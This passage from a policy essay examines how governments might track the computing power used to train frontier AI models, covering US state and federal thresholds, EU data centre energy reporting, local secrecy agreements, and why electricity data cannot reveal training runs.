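Even an accurate computing figure is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the American rule's reliance on computing thresholds. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to catch. This is a better argument against using the figure to decide which models are dangerous than against collecting it. A regulator that received the figures could see when dangerous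 abilities began to appear in smaller training runs and lower the threshold.

### A threshold without a number

California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers their laws cover, but none appears to require a developer to report how many operations it used. Each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. If it decides it hasn't, it files nothing, and the state has no estimate to check.

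The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has the same gap. It would require large developers to register, but the registration statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, not computing power. The public report that must accompany each new model doesn't include it either. Yet the Under Secretary would have to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in hardware and training methods. A record of how much computing each model had used would make that review much easier.

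The bill also counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. A company that modifies another developer's model would therefore need to know how much computing power the original training run used, but the original developer has no duty to tell it.

The quarterly reports on computing power in Governor Newsom's plan would go further than any of these laws. If the legislature adopts the plan and Congress does nothing, California would have better data on computing power than the federal government. The federal government would receive that data only if legislators also wrote a rule for forwarding it.

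### Who knows what is inside a data centre

An authority that doubts a developer's figure for computing power could check it against information about the site where the training happened, but no single body outside the companies has complete information about such a site.

| | Power | Chips | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes, if it owns the machines | Yes |
| Electricity utility | What passes through its meter | No | Usually only the account holder |
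| Grid manager | Requested and peak demand at large sites | No | Usually not |
| Town or county | What the building plans show | Rarely | Sometimes, under a secrecy agreement |
| State or province | Permits for backup generators | Perhaps total spending, if it gives tax breaks on equipment | Sometimes, through the same tax breaks |

Even a data center's operator may not know how much computing power it houses or what that power is used for. Some operators rent out space and electricity to companies that bring their own machines, and have little reason to count those companies' chips. A cloud company knows its chips and its customers, but it may not know whether a customer is training a model or running an existing one.

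### The European database

The EU collects figures on data centres as part of its energy policy. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a more detailed 2024 regulation (Delegated Regulation 2024/1364) cover data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators had to send their first figures to a European database by September 2024 and must now report by 15 May each year. The figures include energy and water use, floor area, and server and storage capacity.

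A country can run its own reporting scheme, in which case operators report to it and the country passes the figures on. Germany does this under its energy efficiency law, which covers data centres from 300 kilowatts. This adds a tier of reporting, but the country must forward the data and use a common set of figures. Neither requirement applies to California's incident reports.

The Commission's first technical assessment, in 2025, suggested that only about a third of the data centres covered had reported. That share is an estimate, because nobody had a complete list of the sites required to report. The low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the largest AI sites were missing, since the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is a small fraction of what a frontier training cluster draws, but the Commission can't assume that they were included.

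The Commission has since worked on a rating scheme that would let customers compare data centres' efficiency. A better rating would encourage operators to report, but it would not show who was training what. Operators do not have to give the database the number of AI chips or the names of tenants, and it publishes only totals for countries and the EU. Reporting is also slow. If a training run lasted from 1 January to late March 2027, the site's figures for that year would not be due until May 2028.

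The database would be most useful to the AI Office as a list of sites to ask about. An official who suspected that a developer had not reported a model could look up the largest sites and ask the developer which of them it had used. However, the rules were written for energy officials, and the Commission keeps figures for individual sites confidential, so the AI Office may need explicit permission to use them this way.

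### Secrecy agreements in American towns

The United States has had no equivalent national database. Utilities report their electricity sales to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, but only by broad customer group, such as homes and businesses. Sales to data centres are therefore combined with sales to shops and offices.

Local officials often know more, but may have agreed not to disclose it. Developers commonly ask a town to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they name the company behind a project. This has a legitimate purpose, because landowners raise their prices and rivals take notice when they learn that a large technology company wants a site. But the agreements can remain in force after that purpose no longer applies. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep the *Oregonian* newspaper from getting records of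 how much water Google's data centres used, which the city treated as a trade secret. The city released the records the next year, and they showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

A secrecy agreement raises $C$ in the forwarding condition $B + qF > C$, because an official who shares the information may face a lawsuit as well as an angry employer. The town gets little from a federal agency in return for the information. Most agreements make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so a federal or state reporting duty would solve more of the problem than a request would.

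States have begun to impose such duties, mainly to protect their electricity grids. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires companies seeking 75 megawatts or more for a new site to tell the utility whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state, because companies often apply in several places and build in one. They must also disclose their backup generators. This helps the grid manager forecast demand, but companies don't have to report their chips or training runs under the law. In California, Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have made data centres report their water use, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the industry.

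In the EIA's new data-centre survey, companies report energy data directly to the agency, so the results do not depend on what a town has agreed to keep secret. The survey could give the federal government its first reliable national figures on the industry's electricity use. But the EIA is a statistics agency, and companies answer its surveys partly because it protects their individual replies. If it passed those replies to a regulator that could suspend their models, companies might give worse answers to the next survey.

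### Why electricity use can't reveal a training run

Even perfect electricity data would leave the most important question open. Take the run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations again, and suppose that each chip actually performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. With 40,000 chips, the run takes

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{26}}{40{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} = 7.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 87 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses 56 megawatts throughout.

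The electricity bill for those 56 megawatts would look much the same if the chips spent the 87 days answering customers' questions, or training twenty smaller models with 6 × 10^24 operations each, below both the American and the European thresholds. If the site had newer chips that did three times as much work for the same electricity, the same bill would correspond to 3.6 × 10^26 operations. A developer can also divide one run between sites in different states, so that each utility sees only part of it. The utility's meter also doesn't measure the electricity that some sites generate themselves from gas.

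More detailed power readings would help a little. Meta reported in its paper on the Llama 3 models (2024) that power use can swing by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips start or pause together during training. A grid manager might recognise this pattern, though data centre operators try to smooth it out to protect their equipment. The pattern also wouldn't reveal how many operations the training run had used or what the model could do.

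The same example shows a weakness in the American cluster threshold. At 10^15 operations per second each, 40,000 chips have a theoretical maximum of 4 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the threshold in the proposed rule. The owner would not have had to report the cluster, even though it could train a frontier model in three months. The developer would have had to report the training run, but the department would have had no report from the cluster's owner to compare it with.

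Electricity data are better for ruling out sites that are too small for the run. A site that draws one megawatt can power only about 700 such chips and would need about 13 years to finish. An authority could therefore ignore thousands of small data centres and question the owners of a few dozen large ones. It could also compare developers' reports with the electricity data, as in the comparison that exposed Salzburg's missing bonds, and notice if a developer had reported a small run while renting a 56-megawatt site for half a year.

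### The case against pooling the data

A complete national record of computing power would be valuable to a thief or a foreign government because it would show where the largest clusters are, who uses them and, under the American proposal, how companies protect them. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

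Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. A competitor that saw a developer's plans for the next six months could guess when the developer's next model would appear and adjust its own release. The total number of operations could help rivals work out how efficient the developer's methods were, especially if those rivals already knew roughly how well the model performed.

Leaving the data scattered has risks too. Utilities, towns and contractors already hold parts of it, and a small town's computers are probably easier to break into than a well-run federal system. The law can also limit what officials do with the data. The Defense Production Act prohibits publishing confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets.

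The security argument is strongest against keeping everything in one file. A regulator that wants to know who is training frontier models needs the developer's name, the estimated operations, the method and the approximate dates. It doesn't need a floor plan or a list of firewalls. It could store the locations of clusters separately from the training figures, let only a few analysts connect the two, and inspect detailed security records at the company's premises. A spy who broke into one file would then learn much less, while an analyst with access to both could still check whether a reported training run was plausible.
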